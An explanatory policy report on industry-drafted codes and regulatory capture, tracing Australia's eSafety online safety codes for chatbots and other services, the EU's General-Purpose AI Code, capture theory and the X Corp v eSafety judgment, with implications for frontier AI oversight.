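# Industry-drafted codes, staff movement and regulator-company contact: cooperation or capture in AI oversight

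## What co-regulation and regulatory capture mean

In co-regulation, industry helps write detailed rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. Governments have long used it for advertising and broadcasting, and more recently for online services and artificial intelligence. It brings officials and companies into regular contact. Critics warn that this contact leads to regulatory capture, a lasting shift in a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it regulates.

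Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a public body that regulates harmful material and conduct online, works this way. On 9 September 2025 it registered six codes that industry associations had drafted, which made them legally enforceable. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, gives the maximum civil penalty as A$49.5 million. The codes apply to app stores, games, pornography sites, generative AI services and companion chatbots. Some of these chatbots can hold sexually explicit conversations with minors, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*.

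Suppose a government asked a regulator with this experience to take on frontier oversight as well, meaning public supervision of the severe risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The regulator would be dealing with some of the same companies, and it would already have contacts inside them, staff who know how they work, and habits formed while negotiating over chatbots. Some of its officials might also have worked for the companies or hope to. Some serious observers argue that these relationships could make frontier oversight easier, while others argue that they could make the overseers too deferential.

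### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Co-regulation covers a wide range between self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, and direct regulation, in which a public authority does both. The European Union has moved along that range over the past decade. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, recounts that EU policymakers at first regarded industry codes as a poor substitute for law. They tried a code on illegal hate speech in 2016 and one on disinformation in 2018. The second drew criticism for its lack of enforcement, and they strengthened it in 2022. The Digital Services Act then gave such codes a formal place in EU law.

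The latest of these instruments is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), published in July 2025. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares it with Australia's industry codes, promises that companies make on their own, and the codes that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, writes under the Online Safety Act 2023.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who approves | Who enforces |
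|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's industry codes | Industry associations | The eSafety Commissioner, by registering the code | The eSafety Commissioner |
| Britain's online safety codes | Ofcom, after consultation | The Secretary of State lays the draft before Parliament, which can reject it | Ofcom enforces the duties in the Act; a company may meet them in other ways |
| EU GPAI Code | Independent chairs, with a leading role for model providers among the participants | The AI Office and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate | The European Commission enforces the AI Act; signing the code is optional |
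| Voluntary company commitments | The company, sometimes in talks with a government | Nobody | The company itself, apart from general law such as the ban on misleading consumers |

Britain's arrangement is close to direct regulation, since Ofcom writes the text and companies comment on it. Australia's is at the other end of co-regulation. eSafety explains that the law there requires the regulator to ask industry for a draft first.

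A regulator's bargaining position also depends on the backstop, the rule or penalty that applies if industry's draft fails. According to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), a code must provide "appropriate community safeguards", and if it does not, the Commissioner may write a binding industry standard instead. The EU's backstop is less certain. If the AI Office had found the GPAI Code inadequate, the Commission could have adopted common rules, but *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that nothing obliged it to. A company bargaining over a draft will compare it with whatever would follow a refusal, so a weak backstop weakens the regulator's position even if its right to refuse is clear.

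### Why legislators let industry draft

The usual reason for having firms draft the rules is their expertise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes two gaps in what regulators of new technology know. Agencies struggle to hire and keep machine learning specialists, and even a well-staffed agency lacks the knowledge that firms build up about how users behave, how engineers tune a system once it is in use, and how managers weigh one aim against another. Dickinson uses these gaps to argue against technology-specific laws altogether. A legislator who has already decided to regulate can instead have firms use their knowledge to write a draft and let officials judge it.

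Speed is another reason for co-regulation. EU legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the negotiations and wrote little detail into the provisions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that formal standard-setting could not supply the detail within the Act's timetable, so the legislators opted for a code. The work took nine months and involved more than a thousand stakeholders. By contrast, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and in 2026 Gardhouse and colleagues still expected those standards only towards the end of the year.

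Legislators also hope that firms will more readily follow rules they helped to write. The EU adds an incentive by letting signatories use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

In return, legislators give up some control over content. The GPAI Code often leaves providers to choose and justify the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art". It lists possible safeguards for AI agents, such as incident monitoring, but does not require them. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this flexibility helps the rules adapt, but expect providers to interpret the same words differently and enforcement to become harder.

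Dickinson argues that dominant firms tend to promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. If that is right, strict rules can benefit an industry's leaders just as lax ones can, so a strict code does not prove that the regulator is independent.

### How capture works

The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", which argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Capture happens because a rule may be worth millions to each regulated firm but only a few dollars to each citizen. The firms therefore organise,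 hire lawyers and lobby, while most citizens never hear of the rule. Politicians and officials respond to the firms that lobby them, and may gain political support or a later job by doing so.

Stigler's theory explains a good deal, but it leaves out campaign groups. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, readily admits it has no role for groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, which have shaped environmental rules. Stigler also proposed to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

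In a 2006 review that Dickinson quotes, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of capture. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which includes ordinary lobbying of a parliament. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow sense suits questions about staff, meetings and codes if "monopolies" is extended to any regulated company.

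Neither sense requires a bribe, and two newer theories explain how officials who seek no personal gain can still come to favour industry. One concerns information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how American agencies make rules, mainly at the Environmental Protection Agency. The law requires an agency to consider everything it is sent, with no limit on volume. Well-funded companies therefore send letters, studies, comments and petitions throughout the life of a rule. Overstretched staff cannot keep up, and public interest groups drop out when they run out of time and money, which leaves industry as the only well-informed participant. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the companies have no plan to manipulate anyone.

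Information capture can also occur when the regulator has too little information rather than too much. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley describes an agency that depends on companies for its facts and lacks the means to review them sceptically. A frontier AI regulator could face either problem, but the remedies differ. Limits on submissions would help an agency that receives more material than it can review, but not one that cannot run its own tests.

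The other theory concerns regulators' outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, regard as higher in status, or know socially, and he calls the result cultural capture. The psychology behind it is fairly well established. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players who wore the label "star" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the labels at random.

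Evidence from regulators themselves is thinner and mostly anecdotal. In 2010, staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," answered the person, who worked for the company's existing bank regulator. The review of its own bank supervision that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned in 2009 is more systematic. David Beim, who wrote it, reported that a number of people thought supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and pursued problems less forcefully as a result. According to ProMarket, none of the supervisors seemed to have acted for material gain. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that the theory is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and nobody collects data on things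 like whose children go to school together.

### Telling capture from cooperation

People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission gets, Olney wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only that one interested person predicted this.

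Their standard is demanding. Anyone who claims capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards industry's interest, and show that industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing that companies benefit from a rule is not enough. Carpenter (2014) notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that industry and the public may want the same thing, or the regulator may have given sensible weight to facts about the firms.

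For AI oversight it makes sense to keep most of this standard and change two parts of it. Evidence of capture is a decision that departs from the regulator's mandate in industry's favour and that the regulator's relationship with industry helps to explain. Contact or agreement with industry is not proof of capture. The test refers to the mandate instead of the public interest because anyone can read a statute, whereas people disagree about what the public interest requires. It does not require intent, because a large number of submissions or a sense of fellowship can influence a decision without anyone having planned it. Dropping intent makes the test easier to meet, so an honest mistake could pass for capture unless the accuser can trace a link between the relationship and the decision. Signs of a link include advice that officials withdrew after a meeting, or a consistent difference between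 the decisions of officials with industry ties and those without. One such decision is evidence, but a finding of capture needs a pattern.

Kwak describes two episodes in American banking that show how the test works. In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That placed Citibank under the more favourable law of South Dakota, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank. The timing looks bad, but a reasonable official could have believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state limits would make credit cheaper, so a departure from the mandate is hard to establish. The second episode is much clearer. The Office of Thrift Supervision let a failing lender, IndyMac, backdate injections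 of capital so that it looked sounder than it was and escaped further restrictions. The agency had failed to enforce its own rules, to a bank's benefit. It also lived on fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have courted them with the promise of light regulation, which provides the link the test requires.

The test can miss industry influence on the mandate itself, because a regulator that faithfully applies a diluted statute would pass. California's legislature passed its 2018 privacy act in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative and, according to Dickinson, relied partly on wording from lobbyists. A vague mandate causes a similar problem, since many codes could count as providing "appropriate" safeguards.

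Capture is less likely if a regulator imposes burdens that companies fought hard to avoid, if the regulator's published reasons hold up when checked against data from outside the industry, or if regulators without comparable ties reach the same decision on the same facts. Refusing an industry draft is also evidence against capture. In April 2025 the Australian Commissioner told industry that its draft codes did too little about, among other things, chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children, and eSafety made the criticism public. But companies can open with a weak draft that they expect to improve, so the final code has to be measured against the statute, not the first draft.

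Even a sound finding of capture doesn't settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and weak when industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public still gains. The difference matters because some of the sharpest warnings about captured AI regulators come from people who would rather not have such regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier developers could wield great influence over a central government regulator, and that capture can happen without corruption. Dickinson would rely on courts and general law instead. Insofar as these arguments rest on capture, they hold only if the capture is strong. Proof that a regulator sometimes gave way to companies would establish only weak capture, which is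 a reason to change how the regulator deals with them.

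## How an industry-drafted code becomes binding in Australia

The Online Safety Act 2021 lets Australian industry make the first attempt at drafting codes. It divides online business into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores and device makers. Parliament intends that associations representing each section should develop a code for it (Australian Government, 2021).

### The steps in the Act

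The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, first sends an association a written notice of the matters its code should cover. She must allow at least 120 days and may extend the deadline. The association writes a draft, publishes it, and gives the public and the companies in its section at least 30 days to comment. It must consider the comments and consult the Commissioner, but the Act does not require it to change the draft in response.

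When an association submits its finished code, the Commissioner checks that the association represents its section of the industry and consulted properly. She also checks that the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" for matters of substantial relevance to the community. In the most recent round, she told the associations her preliminary view and let them revise their codes, a step that the Act's registration rules do not mention.

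A registered code binds every company in the section, including those that do not belong to the association. If a company breaks the code, the Commissioner can issue a formal warning or a direction to comply, and only a company that disobeys the direction faces the civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A company that breaks an industry standard can face a penalty without first receiving a direction. Companies therefore get a chance to correct a breach under a code that they would not get under a standard with the same wording, which gives the associations a reason to agree on a code.

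The Commissioner has her own reasons to prefer a code. Parliament can strike down a standard but, according to eSafety, does not scrutinise industry codes in this way. Her office would also have to draft a standard and consult on it for at least 30 more days. Since both sides gain from agreement, a sceptic would look here for undue concessions. But if the Commissioner finds a code deficient after it has been registered for at least 180 days, she can ask the association to fix it, and she can write a standard if it does not.

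The threat of a standard was also credible by the second round. eSafety (2023) had already refused two of the first-round drafts, which covered material such as child sexual abuse, because they lacked appropriate safeguards.

### The five drafting associations

In July 2024 eSafety began the second round, on material that is unsuitable for children but mostly legal for adults. It sent notices to five associations, which together represent all eight sections. The companies in the table are eSafety's examples of their members.

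| Association | Companies it represents |
|---|---|
| Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association (AMTA) | Ericsson Australia, TPG Telecom, Motorola |
| Australian Telecommunications Alliance (ATA) | Optus, Telstra, Aussie Broadband, Vocus |
| Consumer Electronics Suppliers Association (CESA) | Amazon, Samsung, Sony |
| Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI) | Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok |
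| Interactive Games & Entertainment Association (IGEA) | Sony, Microsoft, Nintendo, Ubisoft, Roblox |

Several associations could share one code. DIGI and the ATA share the social media codes, and AMTA and IGEA join them on the code for messaging and games, according to eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025). The associations also had some influence over who drafted each code. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows that the regulator twice changed the recipients of a notice at industry's request in the first seven weeks, adding DIGI to the notice for equipment and removing IGEA from the one for websites.

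DIGI represented Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all offer general chatbots. None of the members that eSafety names is a specialist companion chatbot company such as Character.AI. eSafety lists only examples, but they suggest that the associations were writing the strictest chatbot rules largely for companies that were not their members.

Pornography sites were in a similar position. Their trade body, the Eros Association, was not among the five. On 20 April 2025 the Commissioner wrote to tell the drafters that their codes were not good enough. In an email that the New South Wales parliament received on 30 April, Dunne (2025), the general manager of Eros, reported seeing nothing further from eSafety about the codes. This gives some support to Dickinson's warning that leading firms favour rules their rivals will struggle to meet. But the finished codes also impose real costs on the drafters'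 own members. Apple and Google, for example, have to check ages in their app stores.

### From notice to registration, July 2024 to September 2025

Under the notices of 1 July 2024, the codes had to keep children away from material such as pornography, high-impact violence and content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and give all users tools to limit their own exposure to it. eSafety influenced the codes before industry wrote a draft by publishing its expectations alongside the notices, in *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act* (2024). It encouraged the associations to put the strongest measures where evidence of harm was growing, and suggested age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age, in proportion to the risk.

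The associations consulted the public from 22 October to 22 November 2024, barely longer than the legal minimum, and invited submissions from more than 250 organisations and individuals. The codes were due on 19 December, but that month industry asked for more time because Parliament had just legislated a minimum age for social media, and eSafety agreed. Industry submitted seven drafts on 28 February 2025. It submitted the app store draft on 27 March, after a further extension that eSafety's *Industry submits draft Codes to protect children from high-impact content* (2025) attributes to recent regulation abroad.

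In her letter of 20 April, the Commissioner took the preliminary view that none of the drafts passed the test. Besides the weak treatment of chatbots, she objected that the drafts left parents to switch on protections that should be on by default. Key codes also lacked age assurance, without which a service cannot be confident that its protections for children reach any children. eSafety said it had raised similar concerns about successive drafts since October, and outside respondents to industry's own consultation had also called for protection at every layer of the industry. The drafts still fell short months later, which suggests that comments alone did not lead the associations to change them very much.

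The industry drafters had until 20 May to resubmit their codes. In internal messages that eSafety (2025) released under freedom of information law, a staff member gave a colleague the date and added, "we're wary we may get a request for extension". This time the drafts arrived on time. Ms Duxbury, speaking for industry, told InnovationAus (*Adult content codes redrafted after eSafety pushback*) that the new versions went beyond asking users their age and required "active age assurance across different layers of the internet". Her group had met the Commissioner to go through each proposed safeguard.

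On 24 June the Commissioner announced that she would register three codes, for search engines, hosting services and internet service providers. Six remained, because the associations now had two codes for social media. She wrote to the associations again that month, asking for clarifications and stronger provisions. One of her main concerns was that the measures on companion chatbots did not cover chatbots inside social media, messaging services or games, so a company could have avoided the measures by putting the same companion into a social network.

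She also made the demand publicly. eSafety quoted her as saying "I will move to developing mandatory standards" if the codes still fell short. By then, industry had indicated it would make some of the changes. She hoped to decide by the end of July but registered all six codes on 9 September, fourteen months after the notices.

Relations between eSafety and DIGI were fairly cool during those weeks. In a letter of 17 June, eSafety (2025) objected to remarks that DIGI's managing director had made in a newspaper about "persistent tensions between privacy and safety", and copied in the Privacy Commissioner and a minister's office. The dispute concerned the minimum age law, not the codes, but a regulator eager to please DIGI would be unlikely to have sent the letter.

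### What the codes require of chatbots

Most stand-alone AI services fall under the code for "designated internet services", a legal category that covers many websites and apps. That code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), applies the same generative AI rules to companions and general assistants if a user could get them to produce any of five kinds of material: pornography, other high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, or instruction in violence. Text counts as material, so text-only companions are covered too. The rules don't apply to a service whose controls make the risk of such output "immaterial", an exemption that may matter most to the makers of well-filtered general assistants.

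A provider covered by the rules must assess, for each kind of material, the risk that Australian children will generate it. High risk puts the service in Tier 1, moderate risk in Tier 2 and low risk in Tier 3. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of the five kinds is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

- **Tier 1:** the provider must introduce age assurance and access controls, "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable", and test whether they work. It must also consult safety groups and academics, and refer to eSafety any serious complaint about its compliance that it cannot resolve.
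- **Tier 2:** the provider may choose between age assurance and technical prevention. If it chooses prevention, it must stop the service producing the material, test its models regularly and fix what the tests reveal.
- **Tier 3:** none of the code's eighteen measures on generated material apply.

A companion app that allows erotic role-play and attracts many teenagers would probably belong in Tier 1 and have to check users' ages before allowing the role-play. A general assistant that sometimes produces sexual text despite its filters might belong in Tier 2, where its maker could improve the filters instead of checking ages. Providers in both tiers must also have enough qualified safety staff, enforce their terms of use, and give users a way to report material.

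The provider makes the first judgement on which tier it is in, and so on whether it needs age checks, which it would have to pay for. It must write down its reasons and be able to show that its method rests on reasonable criteria, including the ages of its users, the number of children with accounts and likely changes to the service.

eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2026) and *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025) require social networks, messaging services and games with a companion chatbot to assess that feature separately from the rest of the service. Platforms that distribute models for others to run have much lighter duties. They must tell customers to obey Australian content law and act against those who do not, but they need not assess the risk of any model.

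All these rules concern what a chatbot produces, but a child can become dependent on a companion that never produces any of the material they list. A briefing by eSafety's staff for a September 2025 meeting with Character.AI, published as *Meeting with Character.AI* (2026), proposed asking how the company tracked dependency and unhealthy relationships. But it kept those questions separate from its explanation of the codes.

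### What changed between the drafts and the registered codes

Comparing the regulator's criticisms of the early drafts with the final requirements shows most clearly what the regulator gained. The last row of the table draws on Digital Policy Alert's *Online industry submitted Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, a short summary of what industry submitted in February 2025.

| Subject | Drafts of February and March 2025 | Registered codes |
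|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Too little on chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children, in the Commissioner's view | Risk assessment and tiered measures for stand-alone chatbots and for those inside social media, messaging and games |
| Age assurance | Missing from key codes | Required for high-risk websites and AI services, search engine accounts, 18+ apps, and social media that allow pornography or self-harm material |
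| Protection by default | Largely left to parents to switch on | Search engines apply their strictest settings to accounts of under-18s; phones and tablets must offer child accounts, and other devices need only offer tools that users can turn on |
| Risk rating | Providers rate themselves in three tiers | The same |

The extension of the chatbot rules to social media, messaging and games is the best evidence that the Commissioner's pressure worked. She identified the gap in June, threatened to write standards, and had the missing provisions by September. She also got much of what she wanted on age assurance, but less on default protection, since parents still have to set up a child's account on a phone or tablet.

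The self-rating that industry proposed survived, along with other provisions that suit providers. Providers need not tell eSafety anything confidential when they report a significant change to a service. No AI service has to submit a compliance report until a year after the code takes effect, and after that eSafety can ask for only one a year. Search engines and app stores got up to six extra months to introduce age assurance. These provisions were not necessarily all concessions. eSafety mentioned none of them in its published criticisms of the drafts in May and June 2025, and may have thought them reasonable from the start. Under the test set out earlier, they would count as evidence of capture only if they left children without appropriate safeguards and contact with industry helped to explain why.

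### Compliance and enforcement since December 2025

The first three codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026. Before then, on 16 October 2025, eSafety used a different power to send legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The notices required the companies to explain how they were meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a separate government statement of what online services should do to keep users safe.

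The answers, which eSafety summarised in March 2026, showed that none of the four had meaningful age checks and that they relied mainly on users to state their own age. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected talk of self-harm.

By then the companies had begun to change what they offered. Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia and removed its chat function for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai put its companions behind a subscription, and Nomi promised further age checks. eSafety links the changes to its notices, but the codes were also about to take effect, and Character.AI had other reasons to act. The September briefing mentions an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. It is therefore hard to say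 how much the codes contributed.

eSafety began enforcing the codes themselves on 19 May 2026, against a "nudify" service, which turns photographs of real people into sexual images. According to eSafety (2026), the service was receiving nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. Its provider, based in Argentina, had not answered when eSafety approached it after the codes took effect. In its *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), eSafety found that the provider had breached two measures, both on age assurance. The provider had 14 days to comply, after which eSafety could seek a penalty in the Federal Court or have search engines delist the site. The provider could also ask eSafety to reconsider and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

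In June, eSafety gave a second generative AI service a direction on the same two measures (*Direction to comply*, 2026). In November, it acted against a messaging or gaming service that had not assessed its risks or handed over its risk profile on request. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, which runs to 6 November 2026, lists only these three cases under the second-round codes and mentions no court penalty for any of them. eSafety withheld the names of all three services on safety grounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether the last two cases involved companion chatbots.

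The 2026 cases against well-known companies on the same list fall under the standards that eSafety wrote itself. eSafety took Telegram to court over terrorist material and obtained formal undertakings from Roblox on protecting children from contact by adults. Roblox is a member of IGEA, so belonging to a drafting association does not prevent eSafety from acting against a company. The standards had been in force over a year longer than the codes and deal with worse material, which may be enough to explain the difference.

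There is little evidence yet of how well the large companies comply with the new codes. The first compliance reports from AI services cannot fall due before March 2027, although eSafety can ask for a risk profile sooner, as the November case shows. A different regime may be in place by then, since Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

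### Industry's view and the critics

In *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025), the five associations called the outcome a significant step towards a safer internet for young Australians. The Commissioner agreed and described the codes as a best-practice example of a regulator and an industry working together. In the same announcement, eSafety assured the public that the codes represent what the industry "itself considers to be proportionate and feasible".

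That is an odd recommendation, because the Act's test is whether a code's safeguards are appropriate for the community, and in February 2025 industry thought much weaker drafts would meet it. A better argument for the process is that companies will find it hard to call a rule unworkable when their own associations wrote it. eSafety used this argument when it announced its action against the nudify service, reminding industry that it had drafted the codes itself. The argument is much weaker against a small foreign provider that probably had no part in the drafting.

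Some outside critics worry about people who had no part in the drafting. Mark Nottingham, a specialist in internet standards, argued that the first-round drafts of 2022 heavily favoured big platforms at the expense of small businesses, community groups and individuals, because a registered code applies to anyone who provides the service. The second-round code for websites partly meets this objection by exempting most informational and business sites from a risk assessment and placing them in the lowest tier. A small forum or chatbot maker still has to do the assessment, without the legal staff of a company like Google.

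Parliament also had little say. The Senate could not disallow the search engine code, which requires age checks for account holders. In August 2025, two months after the code was registered, the Senate instead referred the code's implementation to a committee for inquiry.

Free-market critics doubt that the chatbot rules were needed. AEI argued in October 2025 that evidence of harm in Australia was thin and rested on anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases. Australia's education minister had claimed that chatbots were bullying children and telling them to kill themselves, but the bullying review the minister was launching did not mention chatbots. AEI also described the Commissioner as a public servant in charge of a high-profile government policy, not an independent regulator.

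eSafety has since produced better figures on use. In a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8 per cent had used an AI companion, which it extrapolates to about 200,000 children nationally. Those figures do not measure harm, so part of AEI's objection stands. It is also close to the opposite of a charge of capture, because AEI's complaint is that the Commissioner serves the government's political interests, and it does not accuse her of being soft on the companies.

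## What happens when a regulator refuses industry's draft

In the first round of Australian codes, the Commissioner refused two of industry's drafts and wrote her own rules instead. In the second round, she obtained stronger drafts by threatening to do so again. How much a regulator can gain from such a threat depends on how strict its own rules would be, how long they would take to write, and whether a court would uphold them.

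### A simple model of the bargain

In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed a bargain in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. In their model an official proposes a budget to voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes back to a fixed level, and the less they like that level, the larger the budget the official can get them to accept.

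An industry association that submits a draft code is in a similar position to the official. As an illustration, suppose that a number from 0 to 100 measures how strict a rule is, and that the regulator wants a high number and industry a low one. She accepts a draft of strictness x if

x ≥ pR + (1 − p)S − d

Here R is the strictness of the rule she would write herself, S is the strictness of the status quo, p is the chance that her rule survives in court, and d is the harm from delay. The terms with R and S add up to the strictness she can expect on average if she refuses. She subtracts d because the public goes without the new protections while she writes her rule.

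Let R be 90, S be 20 and d be 10. If her rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, she can expect 83 from a refusal before subtracting d, so the weakest draft she will accept is 73. If the chance is 60 per cent, she can expect 62 and will accept 52. An industry that knew these numbers would offer her the minimum. Casting doubt on a regulator's legal powers can therefore benefit companies even if nobody goes to court.

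The regulator wants the same thing in both cases, so a weak code may reflect a weak backstop rather than capture. Under the Australian Act, she may register a code only if she is satisfied that it provides appropriate safeguards, which limits how far she can give way. If "appropriate" meant a strictness of at least 60, she would have to refuse the draft of 52, although she would rather accept it than go to court. But "appropriate" is vague, so a regulator in a weak position will be tempted to read it generously.

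Delay could matter more in oversight of frontier AI, because developers release new models every few months. A regulator who needed a year or more to write a rule might put the harm from delay at 30 instead of 10, and she would then accept much weaker drafts.

| Chance that her rule survives | Weakest acceptable draft if delay costs 10 | Weakest acceptable draft if delay costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 73 | 53 |
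| 60 per cent | 52 | 32 |

The model leaves out a lot. If both sides knew all the numbers, industry would never submit a draft that the regulator refused, because both do better by agreeing. A refusal in practice suggests that the associations misjudged the regulator, could not get their members to agree on anything stricter, or preferred to risk the regulator's own rule.

The model also allows only one offer, whereas Australian drafts go through repeated rounds of comment. Industry can start with a weak draft to find out what the regulator will accept, and she can reject it without committing herself to writing a standard. A regulator who expects to bargain again may refuse a draft she would otherwise accept, so that companies believe her next time. The Minister can also direct the Commissioner on how to use her power to write standards, so she does not fully control how strict any standard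 she writes would be.

### The first round, from 2022 to 2024

The first round covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The Federal Court judgment *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (Raper, 2026) sets out most of its chronology. On 11 April 2022 the Commissioner sent notices to representatives of all eight sections of the industry, who submitted drafts on 18 November. On 9 February 2023 she told them her preliminary view was that every draft lacked appropriate safeguards, and they sent revised versions on 31 March.

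On 16 June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner registered five codes, including the one for social media. She refused two others, one for email, messaging, chat and online games (which the Act calls "relevant electronic services") and one for websites, apps and online storage. eSafety said at the time that it had wanted firmer commitments to detect known child sexual abuse material on services such as email and cloud storage.

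The search engine draft did not properly cover generative AI, which Microsoft and Google began building into their search engines while industry and eSafety were negotiating. The Commissioner postponed her decision and asked for a new version. In September 2023 she registered a code that covered abuse material generated by AI features as well as material in search results. Sending the draft back added about three months, far less time than a standard would have taken. The original notices were barely a year old, which shows how quickly a rule about AI can go out of date.

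eSafety wrote standards to replace the two refused codes. It published drafts on 20 November 2023, took comments in December, and made the final standards on 21 June 2024. They came into force on 22 December 2024, eighteen months after the refusal. The social media code had taken effect on 16 December 2023, so the refusal left messaging services and websites without binding rules on this material for about a year longer than social networks.

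The Commissioner accepted the drawbacks of refusing, which is hard to reconcile with deference to industry. Even so, the associations' opening drafts in the second round were still inadequate. They seem to have learned that she would refuse a weak final draft, but they had little reason to fear submitting a weak opening one.

### X Corp's challenge

One of the standards then became the subject of a court dispute. Many online services do several things. A social network, for example, usually lets its users send private messages. The first-round codes therefore applied only one code or standard to each service, according to its "predominant purpose". eSafety's draft standards used a similar test, "predominant functionality". DIGI, an association which represents X Corp and others, complained that two slightly different tests would confuse companies and asked eSafety to use the one in the codes.

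eSafety did so for the standard on websites and apps. For the messaging standard it removed the test altogether, and wrote instead that the standard applied "to the exclusion of any industry code". An internal email of 17 May 2024, which Raper quotes, gave the reason: the change would "stop forum shopping" between the messaging standard and the social media code. In other words, eSafety feared that companies would pick whichever set of rules suited them better.

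In guidance issued in November 2024, eSafety explained that a social network with a chat function was likely to count as a messaging service too, and would then have to follow the standard instead of the social media code. That code, which industry had drafted and the Commissioner had registered, would have stopped applying to many of the large networks about a year after it took effect.

X Corp accepted that the social media code bound it, but asked the court to declare that the messaging standard did not. Both sides agreed that X was a social media service. The main question was whether it could also be a relevant electronic service. On 12 August 2026 Raper ruled that it could not.

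The judge relied first on the definitions. A service counts as social media only if its "sole or primary purpose" is social interaction between users, so the Act already classifies such services by what they mainly are. Parliament also knew that social networks had messaging, because the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 bill mentioned messaging on Facebook and Instagram. If a chat function were enough to place a network in both categories, the overlap would be enormous and the test of primary purpose would have little point.

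The Act also has no way to settle conflicts between categories. A standard overrides an inconsistent code, but no provision deals with two conflicting codes or two conflicting standards. The Minister can also set separate Basic Online Safety Expectations for each category. The Commissioner's lawyers conceded that these could in theory contradict each other, and suggested that a company facing a contradiction could explain it in its reports. The judge was unconvinced, because the company would still have failed to meet one set of expectations.

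The judgment's most important point for co-regulation is that Parliament preferred codes to standards. The Commissioner may write a standard only if industry has not produced an acceptable code, no association represents the section of the industry, or industry has failed to repair a registered code that she found deficient. Raper concluded from these limits that the Act gives codes "primacy" over standards. X had helped write the social media code as a member of its section. Applying another section's standard to it would "effectively bypass the consultative industry-led model".

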